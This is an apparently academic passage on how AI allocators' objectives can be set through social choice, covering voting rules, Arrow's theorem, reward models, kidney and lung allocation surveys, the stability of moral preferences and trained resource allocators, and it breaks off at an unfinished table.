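Three voting rules that use the same ballots and give everyone one vote lead the agency to three different choices. If the option with the most first choices wins (plurality), the agency chooses A. If the option with the fewest first choices drops out before a run-off, B is eliminated, its two supporters switch to C, and C beats A by 5 to 4. If the agency compares the options in pairs, it chooses B, which beats A by 5 to 4 and C by 6 to 3.

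The outcome also depends on who is represented. If the agency adds four proxies for children, and they rank the options as the maximin supporters do, C gets seven of 13 first choices and wins under all three rules.

Designers can adopt a voting rule without knowing it. Companies often train language models using a reward model, which learns to score answers from people's choices between pairs of them. Halpern and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, the reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. With three options, the Borda count gives 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, so B wins here with 11 points to 8 each for A and C. Some developers first reduce each comparison to the majority's choice, which turns the method into the Copeland rule. B also wins under this rule, which counts how many pairwise contests each option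 wins.

The company decides whose choices to collect for such training, so it is not a public vote. Steingrüber and Baum treat it as a way of putting values into a system, whoever selects those values. The training can also distort the values it starts from. Practical reward models can't score every answer independently, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that simple models of this kind can rank one answer below another even when everybody prefers the first.

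### What Arrow's theorem implies

Putting D back on the ballot turns B's Borda lead into a tie with C, although all nine stakeholders rank D below C. With four options, a first place earns 3 points, and the totals are 14 for A, 17 for B, 17 for C and 6 for D. C catches up because the maximin supporters rank D between C and B, which widens C's advantage over B on their ballots.

Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that this kind of trouble is unavoidable. His theorem covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options by a finite group into one consistent collective ranking. If such a rule always ranks X above Y when everyone prefers X to Y, and its ranking of X and Y depends only on how individuals rank those two, then it must be a dictatorship, where one person's preferences always prevail.

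The agency therefore can't have a ranking rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions without being a dictatorship. Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson that the independence condition should be relaxed, so that other options can have some influence on how two options are ranked.

Pairwise majorities here rank B above C and C above A, which is consistent. Arrow's theorem rules out a guarantee of consistency for every possible group, but it doesn't show that voting is arbitrary. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majority preferences form a cycle.

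Halpern and colleagues discuss lotteries as a way to handle such cycles. The method chooses the lottery that no other lottery would beat on average in a majority comparison. For the 23 voters, this lottery would pick A with a probability of 27%, B with 64% and C with 9%. If it were used to select a distribution of benefits, though, it would be fair only before the draw.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. If people rate the options on a scale that means the same for everyone, adding up the ratings avoids the problem. But the designer must then compare how strongly different people feel, and voters have a reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues imagine one person who honestly rates an answer at 3 and two others who rate it at 6. By reporting 0, the first person pulls the average down from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6, so using it removes the incentive to exaggerate, but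 it ignores how strongly the outvoted person feels.

A powerful group could go further and change what people want. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that people could manipulate society's values to bias the AI systems that follow those values. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where Baum works, adds in a summary that they could even change who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide.

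### Majority tyranny

A consistent majority can still be unjust. Suppose nine residents have an equal vote on how to divide 9 units of water. A proposal to give five of them 1.8 units each and the other four nothing beats an equal split by 5 to 4.

Unequal votes can protect minorities, as the US Senate does for small states by giving every state two seats. They can also give a vocal minority too much influence. Seth Baum recalls Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from whoever wrote to it most and picked up obscenities from such a minority.

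Another remedy is to let minorities influence the result in proportion to their size. Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023), in *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, designed a traffic light that polls approaching drivers every five seconds about which goal it should pursue. Separate networks score each action for each goal, and the votes determine how much each network counts. Suppose 60% of drivers want fewer stops and 40% want shorter waits, with these scores:

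| Action | Score for fewer stops | Score for shorter waits | Majority rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the light | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Switch the light | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Under majority rule the light stays as it is, because the minority's goal has no weight. The light switches under the proportional rule, because switching hinders the majority's goal only a little and helps the minority's goal a great deal.

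Proportional weights don't guarantee anyone a minimum, however. To guarantee one, the designer has to exclude some matters from the vote. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, recommend considering Sen's condition of liberalism, which leaves certain decisions to individuals. For instance, someone who objects to nudity could have their own phone block it, whatever other users think. Sen showed that no rule can always combine this freedom with other desirable conditions.

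Water is harder to handle this way than a phone, because what one resident takes is no longer there for the others. The agency could still forbid any division that leaves someone without enough to drink. Conitzer and colleagues also raise the possibility of separate AI systems for groups that disagree, but a town with one reservoir can't split up. The charge of tyranny therefore holds against a majority with unlimited power. Limiting what the majority can decide answers the charge, but the agency needs a moral argument for those limits.

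### The people affected

One view is that the people affected by an allocation should set the allocator's objective. For example, a town would decide how to share its own water, rather than the whole country deciding for it. This view assumes that people are entitled to a say in decisions that affect them, that they usually know better than outsiders what is good for them, and that the designer can identify who is affected.

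It can be hard to identify everyone affected. The traffic light polls only the drivers on the incoming lanes and leaves out pedestrians and residents who breathe the exhaust. Seth Baum makes a similar point about self-driving cars that learn from their passengers. He cites a study in which the energy such cars used per mile varied by 13% depending on their programming. Passengers gain from faster travel, while everyone else, including people not yet born, bears most of the environmental harm. If the designer gives a vote to everyone whom some option might harm, the voters may again be the whole public.

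Supporters can reply that people should have influence in proportion to what they stand to lose. This works in clear cases, since a household that may lose its water supply has more at stake than a distant taxpayer. In closer cases, someone must decide which losses matter most, which is part of what the vote was supposed to settle.

Affected people also have a personal stake in the allocations they judge. If the three recipients in the running example care only about their own benefit, the first prefers C, the second B and the third A. B beats both A and C by 2 to 1, but only because it gives two of the three recipients more than each alternative does. The majority therefore chooses the same distribution as the Nash product, but out of self-interest rather than fairness.

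### A fair procedure

Gabriel and others start from disagreement itself. Steingrüber and Baum reconstruct the argument roughly as follows:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what is right, so nobody can prove to everyone that an objective is correct.
2. Imposing a disputed objective on people without a justification is an illegitimate use of power.
3. A procedure in which everyone affected has a fair say can provide a political justification where a theoretical one is missing.

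The conclusion is that a fair procedure should settle the objective. The procedure doesn't have to be a vote. Gabriel also considers looking for principles that people with different moral outlooks could all endorse, and principles they would choose without knowing their own place in society.

Steingrüber and Baum question whether an AI system's values coerce its users, as the second premise requires. A person who dislikes one chatbot's values can use another. The premise is much more convincing for public services and monopolies, since a homeless household can't take its application to a rival allocator. Steingrüber and Baum favour combining expert judgement with public participation, along with safeguards against AI monopolies.

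People also disagree about which procedures are fair, which casts doubt on the third premise. Supporters can answer that people often accept a result they dislike if they accepted the procedure beforehand. The nine stakeholders would probably agree on pairwise voting before anyone knows the rankings, but afterwards the four who favour A have a strong reason to insist on plurality. A designer who relies on this answer should therefore settle the procedure before collecting the votes.

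### Weight spread over rival theories

The last answer treats moral disagreement as uncertainty. Its premises are that nobody can be sure which moral theory is right, that it is reckless to ignore a theory with a fair chance of being right, and that a designer can combine the theories' verdicts. It follows that the objective should give each theory some weight. One way to do this is to maximise expected moral value, which is the average of the theories' scores weighted by their probabilities. Baum and Slavkovik also average over possible circumstances, so their formula covers uncertainty about the facts as well.

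Clatterbuck (2025), in *A Moral Parliament Tool for Navigating Bioethical Disagreements*, applies the idea to health spending. The tool, developed at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives seats in a parliament to moral outlooks. This parliament has six outlooks, including a utilitarian one, a libertarian one and one that puts people in immediate danger first. When the outlooks have equal seats, maximising expected moral value gives slightly more than half of the infectious-disease budget to vaccine projects. Maximin, which favours the least satisfied outlook, gives more of the money to antiviral drugs. If the parliament can fund only one project, it votes for vaccine outreach.

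The obvious objection is to the premise that a designer can combine the verdicts, because the result depends on the rule for combining them and on who chose the six outlooks and gave them equal weight. Splitting one outlook into two similar ones would double its influence.

Clatterbuck would reply by trying different parliaments and rules to see which results hold. Adding utilitarians and supporters of long-term reform moved still more money to vaccines, though perhaps less than one might expect. The projects were hypothetical and were assumed to have roughly equal effects, so little can be concluded about real budgets. Still, choosing an option that does well under many reasonable weightings requires less precision about the weights than choosing one that wins under only a few.

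### Does aggregation only relocate the moral choice?

Baum and Slavkovik argue that combining people's views can't replace moral reasoning and "merely relocates it—often opaquely". Designers turn to the public because they can't agree on how to weigh dignity against free expression, or total benefit against equality. They then have to decide whose views count, how to represent each person's input and which rule to use to combine them. These decisions affect the outcome, so they need a moral justification too. Baum and Slavkovik still consider combining views necessary, provided that designers state their assumptions and let others challenge them.

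They present this as an argument against Conitzer and colleagues, but the two papers are closer than that suggests. Conitzer and colleagues themselves list who gives input, in what form and with what weight as questions that need careful answers, and they do not claim that voting theory can answer them without moral judgement. They argue that a system built with the help of voting theory will probably be fairer, more accurate on questions of fact and more widely accepted. They cite research on voting to support the claim about accuracy, while the other two benefits are plausible predictions. Showing that moral choices have moved elsewhere doesn't refute any of the three.

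Moving a moral choice can also make it easier. People who will never agree on A, B or C may agree that an option that loses to every alternative in a pairwise vote should not win. That principle rules out plurality, which picked A. If they also agree that an option that beats every alternative should win, they must reject the run-off too, and B is the choice. Both principles are moral commitments, but they are general, and people can discuss them before knowing whom they will benefit.

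The critique is strongest where nobody made the choice openly, as when a company trains a reward model and ends up using the Borda count without having chosen it. It applies equally to the other answers, because a designer's theory or a moral parliament also depends on decisions about who and what counts. Seth Baum goes further, suggesting that whether a system follows a vote or a fixed theory often matters little. An allocator that counts future people may behave much the same under either, and very differently from one that ignores them.

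### One decision or thousands

When outcomes are uncertain, the designer must also decide on whose behalf the agent takes risks. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An agent can stand in for the person who would otherwise make the decision, such as a driver or a local official, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of such agents.

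In one of Thoma's cases, a rescue centre can send its only team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but Thoma argues that a human coordinator could reasonably prefer to save one person for certain.

If a designer programs 100 such decisions, always taking the certain option saves 100 people, while always taking the risk saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Caution that seems reasonable in a single case therefore saves about 50 fewer people on average over all 100. In a second case, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such moments, staying in lane kills 300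 people on average and changing lanes kills 200.

Most designers adopt the second perspective without discussing it, because an agent that maximises the expected value of its objective is neutral about risk. But the argument for neutrality depends on the numbers. Thoma also mentions a version of the rescue case in which the risky option has only a 34% chance of saving three, so it saves 1.02 on average. Over 100 decisions, the risky option would then do worse than the certain one about 46% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would take roughly 27,000 decisions.

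The risks must also be independent. Copies of one program share the same errors, so if the program overestimates the chance of success, it does so in every rescue and the errors don't average out.

Thoma sees serious drawbacks to both approaches. Letting people choose their own agent's attitude to risk respects reasonable disagreement, but it will almost certainly lead to more deaths overall. Imposing risk neutrality saves more lives, but it gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and some of the results will conflict with those individuals' considered judgement.

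In the rescue case, however, the coordinator isn't the one in danger. If the four people at risk didn't know which accident they would be in, each would have a one in four chance of rescue under the cautious policy and three in eight under the risky one, so they would have reason to side with the designer.

An agent can't follow both policies in the same situation, which also makes it hard to share responsibility. Thoma points out that it seems unfair to hold designers responsible for the extra deaths that cautious settings cause, and equally unfair to blame a car's owner for a gamble that made sense only across the whole fleet.

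## What people say when they are asked to set the objective

Designers who want an allocator to follow other people's values usually ask those people to make choices, then fit numbers to the answers. Researchers have tried this with kidneys, donated food and games played for money, and the US transplant network has done it for lungs. People's answers depend a good deal on the form of the question, and many people answer the same question differently a few days later.

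### Weights for a kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. A program looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. If several sets tie, the program picks one for reasons unrelated to the patients. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, let members of the public decide how to break such ties.

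They first asked 100 online workers which patient characteristics a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought to ignore. Eighty listed age as one to consider, and 10 listed it as one to ignore. For health-related behaviour, such as diet and drug use, the counts were 53 and 5, and for general health they were 44 and 9. Having dependents came next, with only 18 and 5. The question had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised the count for age.

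Another 289 people then chose between patients who differed in age, drinking before diagnosis and a history of skin cancer. Each characteristic had two options, which made eight profiles and 28 pairs. Everyone judged all 28 pairs, taking seven minutes on average.

To turn the 8,092 choices into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile i a score pᵢ so that people choose i over j with probability

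pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The last column applies this formula to the published scores:

| Age | Alcoholic drinks | Other health | Score | Chance of being chosen over the first patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | healthy | 1.000 | – |
| 30 | 1 a month | cancer in remission | 0.236 | 19% |
| 30 | 5 a day | healthy | 0.103 | 9% |
| 70 | 1 a month | healthy | 0.070 | 7% |
| 30 | 5 a day | cancer in remission | 0.036 | 3% |
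| 70 | 1 a month | cancer in remission | 0.024 | 2% |
| 70 | 5 a day | healthy | 0.011 | 1% |
| 70 | 5 a day | cancer in remission | 0.003 | 0.3% |

The scores predict how often people will choose one patient over another, not how much more it matters to save that patient. An allocator that added up the scores would save one patient of the first kind rather than seven patients, one of each other kind, whose scores total 0.48. Nobody in the survey faced such a choice. Freedman and colleagues therefore used the scores only to choose among sets of swaps that gave the maximum number of transplants.

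In simulations covering five years, the ordinary program and the adapted one each matched about 62% of patients. The ordinary program treated the eight profiles alike, while the adapted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs whose blood types are hard to match, such as those with a type O patient.

Replacing the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, barely changed who was matched. A designer may therefore need only people's ranking of the patients to break ties. A ranking is much easier to justify from such a survey than the claim that one patient counts four times as much as another.

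Freedman and colleagues advised against using these weights in a real exchange, which they thought should involve patients, donors and surgeons. Their scores also average all respondents together. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) examined differences between people, using survey data from the same group at Duke University. Other members of the group asked whether a single respondent would give the same answers twice.

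### Models that vote on food donations

WeBuildAI gave the people affected a more direct role. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) built it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers carry surplus food from donors to organisations that distribute it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff each helped to build models of their own priorities on factors such as travel distance and local poverty. For each donation, every person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings.

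The participants also said how much each group's votes should count, and on average they gave the most weight to the charity's staff. They therefore helped decide whose views counted, although the researchers had chosen whom to ask. Lee and colleagues reported that participants felt their models represented them, and that the process improved perceived fairness and the distribution of donations. It also revealed inconsistencies in how the staff had been making decisions.

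Keeping a separate model for each person, instead of a single average like the kidney survey's, lets people inspect and correct their own model. But a model that votes on someone's behalf for months stops representing them if their priorities change.

### The same question on another day

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared every time with the patients and their characteristics in a different order. In the larger of two experiments, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. People gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three pairs that almost everyone decided the same way, and 86% to 88% of the time on three pairs that divided opinion.

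These figures make people seem more consistent than they are, because a person's usual answer is by definition the one they gave at least half the time. Someone who chose each of 20 answers by tossing a coin would still give their usual answer about 59% of the time on average. A person who gives their usual answer 86% of the time, with no pattern to the exceptions, will contradict themselves about 24% of the time when asked twice.

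The best predictor of unusual answers was how close the two patients were in the priority implied by the person's other choices. Haste doesn't seem to be the cause. People were asked to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. On the disputed pairs, they also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 in one case. Having many characteristics to compare doesn't explain the unusual answers either, since the patients in one of the easy pairs differed in all five.

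Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session, then compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients:

| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80% |
| Different people | 73% |
| Fixed rule that never changes, different sessions | 89% |

People agreed with themselves only slightly more than they agreed with strangers. But the last row shows that models trained on 60 answers disagree 11% of the time even when the same rule produced all the answers, so about half of the 20% disagreement within a person may come from the method rather than the person.

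*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with more people. It analysed the 404 who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks. On average, those 404 changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

Some people changed by taking fewer characteristics into account as the sessions went on, while others seemed to change at random. Models' prediction error rates were 5% to 16% higher for the least stable people than for the most stable, and the errors for the least stable people grew over time.

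Two thirds of the people who passed the checks are missing from these results, and those who kept returning may differ from the rest. No respondent in either study had a personal stake in who received a kidney, and Boerstler and colleagues think doctors or patients might give different results. Still, two studies with different characteristics and very different sample sizes found about the same amount of instability, so the instability is unlikely to be an accident of one questionnaire.

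### Preferences that depend on past allocations

Some answers that appear inconsistent could be sensible responses to what happened between them. Suppose a health service has 10 doses of a vaccine each week for two equally large and equally vulnerable districts. In the first week, a delivery problem sends all 10 to the north. Someone who would have chosen 5 and 5 that week may want to send all 10 to the south the next week. If each week is modelled separately, these look like two different answers to the same question, although the person wanted equal totals throughout.

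In *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023) studied people's preferences about allocating scarce medical resources in an imaginary epidemic. In their small experiments, participants' views on an allocation depended on earlier allocations and on how they expected it to affect different social groups.

*Modeling and Learning Dynamic Moral Judgments towards Allocations in High-stakes Domains* (2025), a later working paper by the same researchers, treats the allocations as a sequence of states and uses a reward function to describe how good a person finds each state. If the state includes what each district has already received, a single reward function can explain both answers about the vaccine. This makes the model larger, so it needs more answers to fit. The designer also has to decide how far back the record should go, which is another way of choosing the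 period.

### What an unstable answer implies

Suppose a stakeholder sees the same two patients ten times and chooses P eight times and Q twice. What the allocator should do depends on why the answers varied:

| Explanation | Example | What would respect the stakeholder's view |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue or distraction | Q only at the end of long sessions | Choose P |
| Near indifference | Q at random moments | Treat the patients as tied |
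| A change of mind | P eight times, then Q twice | Choose Q |
| Dependence on history | Q whenever someone like P got the last kidney | Add past allocations to the question |

These cases look the same if an elicitation method records only the total of eight to two. Even the full sequence of choices may not be enough to tell them apart. If someone stops considering patients' criminal records in the third session, they may have decided on reflection that the records are irrelevant, or they may be saving effort. Keswani and colleagues argue that an allocator should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but can't tell which it is from choices alone. Asking people for their reasons would help, although they can be wrong about them.

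Random variation in people's answers affects the majority's choice less than it affects the weights. In one of the disputed pairs studied by Boerstler and colleagues, 72% of all answers favoured the same patient, and people gave their usual answer 88% of the time. If everyone departed from their real preference equally often, about 79% of people really favoured that patient. Such variation pulls a majority towards one half but doesn't reverse it. The correction fails if people on one side answer less consistently than those on the other.

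The weights are more sensitive. In the Bradley-Terry model, a person who chooses P over Q 99% of the time gives P a score 99 times as high as Q's. If they choose P 86% of the time, the ratio falls to about 6. A score fitted to many people's answers therefore reflects both how many of them prefer P and how consistently they choose it. This is another reason to use such scores to rank options but not to add them up.

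A designer can't simply leave out the difficult questions. They reveal the most about where a person draws the line, and methods that choose the most informative question to ask next may well choose them. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) examines such methods and concludes that using them requires carefully considering how variable the answers are likely to be.

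Answers vary most when the person sees little difference between the options, so one could argue that the variation matters little, because either choice is nearly right by that person's own standards. Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients are not indifferent, even if the person judging them is. The patients' stake doesn't make one of the two answers correct, but it does give them a claim to a tie-break that someone can defend to them, such as time on the waiting list or a lottery, instead of one that depends on the day of the survey.

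### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

A different approach is to ask people for a general principle and vary what they know when they choose it. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (Weidinger et al., 2023) reports five studies that did this, with 2,508 participants. The "veil of ignorance" is Rawls's term for not knowing one's own place in society.

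The participants belonged to groups that harvested resources, with some members better placed than others. Each chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that could help the group. The assistant would either increase the total harvest, which meant mostly helping those already well placed, or give priority to the worst-off. Only some participants knew their own position when they chose.

People behind the veil of ignorance, who did not know their own position, chose the principle that favours the worst-off more often than people who knew theirs. Neither political views nor differences in attitude to risk adequately explained the results, so people behind the veil do not seem to have been simply insuring themselves against a bad position. They also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choice.

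The veil also seems to have made the choices more durable. When participants later learned their position and could choose again, those who had chosen behind the veil were more likely to keep their principle, even if it now put them at a disadvantage. This stability differs from that in the kidney studies because it concerns resistance to self-interest, and it was tested soon after the first choice.

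The studies support a modest role for prioritising the worst-off. People chose between two principles, neither of which was the Nash product or a guaranteed minimum. A preference for helping the worst-off over maximising the total is compatible with anything from a mild priority for them to maximin.

### Training an allocator to win votes

People can also judge an allocator after experiencing its decisions. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained an allocator to win its recipients' votes. Players received unequal sums of money and decided how much to put into a joint fund. The fund grew, and the allocator divided the proceeds among the players. They tried two ways of dividing the money, then voted for the one they preferred.

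The allocator learned to reduce the initial inequality and to give little to players who held back. In effect, it measured each player's contribution against what that player had available, and a majority voted for it over rules that people had designed. The researchers did not specify an equity measure, but they chose the voters, the initial inequality between players and the alternatives on the ballot. Training on votes rewards an allocator for pleasing the majority, so a group made up mostly of rich players might have produced a different policy.

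### Training an allocator to raise earnings

In a later project, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) trained an allocator to maximise players' total earnings from a shared pool, rather than their votes. The pool starts at 200 units and can't grow beyond that. In each round the allocator offers some of it to four players, who keep what they like and return the rest, which then grows by 40%. If the allocator pays out a full pool, the players must return about 71% of it to refill it.

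To train the allocator, the researchers first recorded people's games and built neural networks that imitated the players. The allocator practised on these imitations, and 40 groups of real people then played 40 rounds under it. Other groups played under fixed rules:

| Allocation rule | What happened with real players |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | Pool usually collapsed; all four players still active at the end in 5% of games |
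| Half equal, half proportional | All four still active in 30% of games |
| In proportion to what each player last returned | Pool lasted in 60% of games, but never with all four players |
| Trained allocator | Pool lasted in 65% of games, and in 55% of those with all four players |

Equal shares let people keep everything at the others' expense. Under proportional shares, a player who returned nothing once received nothing from then on. The trained allocator produced about 150% more surplus than the proportional rule, which was the best of the others, and had a Gini index of just over 0.2, compared with nearly 0.4 for the proportional rule. But it kept everyone playing in only 36% of all games (55% of 65%), which is less often than these figures suggest and not far above the half-and-half rule.

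The allocator had learned to be generous and fairly equal when the pool was large and stricter when it was small. It cut off players who returned too little, typically for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a larger offer. Its objective did not include equality, but lasting exclusion reduces the total in this game because players who receive nothing have nothing to return. If some recipients could never contribute, the same objective would give the allocator no such reason to include them.

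### The rule that players preferred

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the trained allocator. With R units in the pool, the share of the offer that players receive equally is

w = (R / 200)^22,

and the rest is proportional to what each player last returned. For a player who returned nothing, this gives:

| Pool | w | Offer to that player |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.00 | 50.0 |
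| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 160 | 0.007 | 0.3 |

Players could return only whole units. When the pool was below about 169, a player who had returned nothing received less than one unit, so they could not return anything until the others refilled the pool.

With real players, the simple rule earned about as much as the trained allocator and divided the money more equally. The researchers then retrained the allocator on a larger set of games and compared the two again, with 80 groups each. This time the allocator earned somewhat more, but the simple rule still divided the money more equally. The players clearly preferred the simple rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again.

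The players therefore disagreed, at least at the margin, with the objective the researchers had chosen for them. But they may have preferred the simple rule partly because they had received a clear explanation of how it worked. To separate a dislike of inequality from a dislike of rules that nobody can explain, a test would have to explain both rules equally well.

The two projects differ in what the allocator learned to do and whom it served:

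| | Trained on votes (2022) | Trained on earnings (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Players' votes | Total that players keep over all rounds |
| What it divides | Proceeds of a joint fund, among players with unequal starting sums | A pool that each round's choices can enlarge or use up |
| What it learned | Compensate for unequal starts; give little to those who hold back | Share equally when the pool is full; exclude briefly when it is low |
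| Whom it serves | The majority who vote | All players added together, including their later selves |

Votes show what players think of a rule, but only after they have experienced it, and players may undervalue later benefits. Total earnings include those benefits but don't reflect objections to how the rule treats someone. The two allocators had different objectives, yet both ended up combining redistribution with penalties for free riders, which is some evidence for that combination in games of this type. The evidence doesn't extend to allocators whose recipients can't contribute anything, such as patients waiting for an organ.

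*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) extended the approach to simulated networks with many overlapping pools. Equal shares again led to collapse, while proportional shares kept about half the population cooperating, with a Gini index of about 0.65. A trained planner raised cooperation to nearly 100%, with an index of about 0.3, partly by protecting poorly connected members and redistributing from the best connected. No people took part, and the simulated members tended to copy neighbours who did better, so we can't tell from the results whether anyone would accept such a rule.

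### Learning the value systems of a society

Most of these methods produce one objective for everyone. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) instead sort people into groups with similar priorities and learn a policy for each. They assume that people largely agree on what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them.

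In one test, firefighters in a burning building pursue two values, professionalism and proximity, where proximity means saving lives no matter what. Suppose one action scores 3 on professionalism and 1 on proximity, and another scores 1 and 4. Someone who weights professionalism at 0.7 and proximity at 0.3 rates the actions 2.4 and 1.9 and chooses the first. Someone whose weights are 0.4 and 0.6 rates them 1.8 and 2.8 and chooses the second. The program has to work out both the scores and the weights from people's answers.

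For each pair of action sequences, it asks a person which one is better by each value separately and which one they prefer overall. It then proceeds as follows:

1. From a first set of answers, estimate a reward for each value and a few sets of weights, one per group.
2. Let an agent act in the environment, using the current weights, to produce new sequences of actions.
3. Ask a random selection of people to compare some of these sequences.
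4. Move each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their answers.
5. Adjust the rewards and weights to fit the answers better, with priority for agreement on what the values mean.
6. Improve the agent's policy for each set of weights, and return to step 2.

The new comparisons matter because rewards that fit a fixed set of answers can fail once an agent exploits them. An earlier version of the method, without steps 2 and 3, produced very poor policies in both tests.

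To decide how good a grouping is, the researchers combine two measures. Representativeness is the average share of people's overall preferences that their group's weights predict correctly. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree. The method tries to minimise

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

Dividing people into more groups usually fits individuals better but makes the groups less distinct. This formula favours fit, so using it is a decision about how much individual variation an objective should keep.

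The tests used simulated people whose true weights the researchers knew:

| Test | Values | Simulated people | True value systems | Groups found | Preferences predicted correctly | Disagreement between the most similar groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 2 | 15 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 97% | 5% |
| Car on a road grid | 3 | 28 | 14 | 4 to 6 | 91% | 4% |

The closest existing method predicted 92% and 89% correctly. The improvement is clear for the firefighters but small for the car. In the car test, the program also matched only 75% of people's judgements about one of the values, comfort.

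Applying this to real people would be harder. The simulated people had fixed weights, but real people in the kidney studies changed up to a fifth of their answers to repeated questions. With answers that inconsistent, two groups that disagree on only 4% or 5% of comparisons would be very hard to tell apart. People would also have to answer many questions. Before the program asks anything new, each person makes 100 overall comparisons and another 100 for each value, which comes to 300 in the firefighter case and 400 in the car case.

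Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also report that fewer than half of the policies the groups received in the firefighter test were among the best possible, though most came close. They add that two groups with different weights sometimes received the same policy, and that the method shares the drawbacks of weighted sums.

Separate policies work for cars because each passenger can ride in one that follows their group's priorities. In a town with one reservoir, officials could only use the method to learn how many distinct positions there are and who holds them, which is useful before a vote but doesn't replace it.

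### The US lung allocation score

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs organ allocation in the United States, has used people's answers to help set a rule for who gets lungs. From 2005 it ranked candidates by a lung allocation score, which combined how long a patient could expect to live over the next year without a transplant and with one. Experts within the network gave the first figure twice the weight of the second.

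In March 2023 the network replaced this with a composite score that covers more goals:

| Goal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Helping patients who would soon die without a transplant | 25% |
| Survival after the transplant | 25% |
| Priority for patients under 18 | 20% |
| Fair access for patients who are hard to match because of blood type, height or immune sensitivity | 15% |
| Priority for people who once donated an organ | 5% |
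| Efficient transport of the lungs | 10% |

*Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021) describes how the network chose these weights. The network invited patients, donor families, transplant professionals and the general public to compare the goals in pairs and judge how much more important one was than the other. Its lung committee treated the answers as advice and considered them together with simulations of what different weights would do. The committee then proposed the weights, and the board of directors approved them.

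Unlike in the kidney survey, people compared goals instead of patients and judged how much more important one goal was than another, so their answers bear directly on the objective's weights. But such comparisons are abstract. Under the final weights, being under 18 earns four fifths as many points as the maximum for urgency. Someone who agrees that children should have priority may not have that much priority in mind.

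The number of points a patient gets for each goal depends on scales that specialists draw up, not on the weights. Errors in those scales can prevent a weight from having its intended effect. Within months of the change, the network found that candidates with blood type O were receiving fewer transplants than expected, and in September 2023 it gave them more points.

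## How language models allocate when nobody sets the objective

A charity can paste ten applications for emergency grants into a chatbot and ask it to divide 1,000 among the applicants. Nobody has chosen an equity measure or an ethical weight, but the model still returns ten amounts that favour some applicants over others.

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, traces such tendencies to the human writing that a language model first learns from and to its developer's later training on people's judgements of its answers. A company that trained its model to be agreeable may therefore influence who gets a grant, although nobody gave it that authority.

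### Twenty models hand out work

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models allocate work among 12 recipients, smaller language models of very unequal ability. Each run had 50 tasks, either mathematics problems or questions that required combining several facts. If a recipient failed, the allocator could give the task to another, so a run lasted about 100 rounds. The researchers grouped the tasks so that the same recipients did well throughout a run. An allocator could therefore get more correct answers by relying on the best few, but this would leave the others with little work.

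Efficiency was the return on investment, meaning correct answers divided by cost, where longer answers cost more. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini index of the number of tasks each recipient received. The score multiplied the two, much as the AI Economist's planner multiplied equality by productivity. These are some of the models' results, followed by three simple rules:

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
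|---|---|---|---|
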